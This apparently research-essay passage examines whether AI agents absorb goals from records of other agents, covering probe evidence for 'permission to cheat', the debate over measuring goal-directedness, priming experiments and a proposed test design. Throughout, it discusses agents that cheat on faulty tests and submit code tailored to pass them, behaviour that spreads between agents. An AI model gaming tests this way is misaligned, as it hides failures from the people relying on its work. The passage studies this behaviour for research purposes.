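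### Looking for permission inside a model

Vaid also used a probe to look for signs of permission in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. A probe is a simple test that finds the direction in which activations move when the context contains a certain piece of information. Vaid built this one from the difference in activations between prompts with and without a statement that cheating on the tests was permitted. On the resulting scale, 0 is the average for an agent working alone and 1 is the average for an agent with permission to cheat.

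Agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.61), while those that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35 (0.22 to 0.47). So seeing an accepted cheat moved the model about halfway toward the state it was in when told that cheating was fine.

This is a clever way to test the permission account without relying on what agents write, but the result is ambiguous. If the two groups are independent, the difference of 0.14 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.32, so the labels may have had no effect on the probe. Most of the shift occurred without the labels, perhaps because seeing a teammate cheat already suggests that cheating is allowed. Or the probe may respond to any text about getting around tests, whether or not the text implies permission. Testing a record with a cheat clearly marked as forbidden would help distinguish these explanations. If that record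 also scored around 0.35, the probe would be measuring the topic rather than permission.

A probe also can't show that the model uses what the probe detects. To test that, Vaid would have to push the activations along the probe's direction and see whether cheating increased. The probe evidence also comes from a single small model, while most of the behavioral results come from gpt-5.6-luna.

### Whether a model's goal can be measured at all

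All of this assumes that it makes sense to ask which goal a model has. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure this objectively. They criticize a definition under which a system is directed toward a goal to the extent that the goal predicts its behavior. A mouse that keeps moving toward cheese counts as wanting cheese, but it might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Any goal has more and less specific versions, and the same behavior can fit many of them.

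It is also hard to tell which goal the cheating agents are pursuing. An agent that submits code tailored to a faulty test might be trying to pass that test, get its work accepted, do what the team does, or complete the assignment as it understands it.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system doesn't solve the problem, because different systems can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but classifiers that tried to identify the task from a network's weights did no better than chance. They add that part of a goal can lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be after cheese without representing cheese.

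These are good reasons to distrust a single score for how goal-directed a model is, but weaker reasons to distrust a comparison between accounts. "Passing the test" and "getting the work accepted" predict different behavior when the reviewer accepts work for a reason other than passing the test. If two descriptions never predict different behavior, it matters little which is right. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves recommend simulations that track whether behavior persists, responds to norms and changes under intervention, an approach similar to the three tests.

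Their classifier experiment also doesn't show whether a particular model represents a particular goal. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) reports such a representation in Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B. The researchers gave the model a list of small programming jobs, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier text) whose output encoded the next job. They could describe that job correctly over 90% of the time from a point three tokens (short pieces of text) before the model started on it. When they inserted the same output while the model processed a program in another language, the model wrote different code to do the same job in up to 96% of cases.

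That flexibility distinguishes a goal from a copied pattern, so this is a good answer to the objection, but only a partial one because the prompt had stated every job. When a model had to infer a rule from examples, the method identified the rule in only 36% of cases on average.

The study also suggests how a record could gain influence over an agent. A model of this kind can't carry a thought forward through a long text, because each step uses up a layer. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it keeps rereading its task and comparing it with the progress so far. When they swapped in what a larger set of 250 heads read from another task's description, the model took up that task's next job about 94% of the time. If agents keep recomputing their goals in this way, the instructions and the record compete at every step, and an agent may lose an inferred goal as soon as the record is gone.

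### A machine version of the 2004 study

The closest existing experiments on models test priming. In *The Power of Stories*, Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) gave agents based on Llama 3.1 a story and had them play a game in groups of four. Each agent got ten tokens per round and chose how many to put in a shared pool, which grew by half before the agents split it equally. An agent therefore got back only 0.375 tokens for each one it contributed. Agents contributed more after stories about teamwork than after nonsense. But the prompt told them that the story influenced their behavior, which comes close to an instruction. The stories also contained many words about teamwork. The researchers don't interpret the result as human-like priming.

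In *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*, Ong (2026) showed six older models pictures of kind or selfish behavior before a game in which they could cooperate or defect. Five defected more after the selfish pictures than after the kind ones. This result is less impressive when compared with rounds played without a picture. Qwen 2.5 VL defected in 40% of rounds without a picture, 38% with selfish ones and 30% with kind ones, so the selfish pictures didn't make it defect more. Even kind pictures raised Pixtral-12B's defection rate from 37% to 63%. Step-by-step reasoning nearly removed the difference between kind and selfish pictures in both models. Telling the models to ignore the picture clearly helped only GPT-4o.

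*ImplicitMemBench* (2026) has a cleaner design. A model reads either a text with a theme, such as the sea, or a matched technical text, and then invents names or slogans. The paper describes current models as repeating keywords without absorbing the theme. None of these experiments tests whether a model infers an unstated goal from behavior and then pursues it by other means.

A direct test could give a model the log of an agent planning a staff trip. The agent books a train although a flight is cheaper and faster, chooses a plain hotel near the station over a better one out of town, and orders vegetarian meals at extra cost. The log contains no mention of the climate. A control log has the same number of choices but no common purpose. After reading one of the logs, the model gets an unrelated task: assigning ten computing jobs to data centers, using a table of prices, speeds and power sources.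 It is told only to make suitable choices. The outcome measured is the number of jobs it assigns to centers with low-carbon power.

Copying can't help here because there are no trains to book. A pilot test should first confirm that copies of the model can name the goal when asked. In the experiments by Gusmão and colleagues, models sometimes wrote that a single action fitted every possible goal equally well, so the log must include several choices that suggest the same goal.

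The experimenter could then change one thing at a time:

| Change | Contagion | Deliberate adoption | Inference about the task | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip log implies the goal | More low-carbon choices | More, if the goal seems worthwhile | More | No effect |
| Log comes from an unrelated company, not the model's operator | Effect remains | Effect remains | Little or no effect | No effect |
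| The other agent had reviewed what earlier trips achieved | No difference | Larger effect | No difference | No effect |
| System prompt requires the cheapest centers | Some effect remains | No effect, or an open exception | No effect | No effect |
| The model explains its choices | Leaves out the log | Gives the log as a reason | Treats the log as a sign of what the operator wants | Leaves out the log |

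To test for continuation, one condition should have the model plan a second trip. If the log changes the model's choice of trains but not its choice of data centers, the model has only continued a pattern. Another condition should put the same details in a travel brochure, where nobody chooses anything. If the brochure has as large an effect as the log, that would point to priming.

For the last row, researchers should read the model's thinking as well as its answer. They should also delete the log and the model's own choices after five of the ten jobs. If Sen Sharma and colleagues are right about rereading, the model's choices in the last five jobs should return to normal.

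Models may already prefer low-carbon power, so the experiment also needs a goal that training is unlikely to favor, such as buying from family-owned firms. If models took up only the low-carbon goal, they would resemble the students who hurried only if they needed money.

Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in a single choice takes about 1,570 runs per condition, which a researcher could complete in a day. But running one log thousands of times would measure only the effect of that log. In Vaid's large networks, cheating spread on one problem and never appeared on the other, so a convincing test would need dozens of different stories and tasks. Researchers could then give the same materials to people, with far fewer runs for each story.
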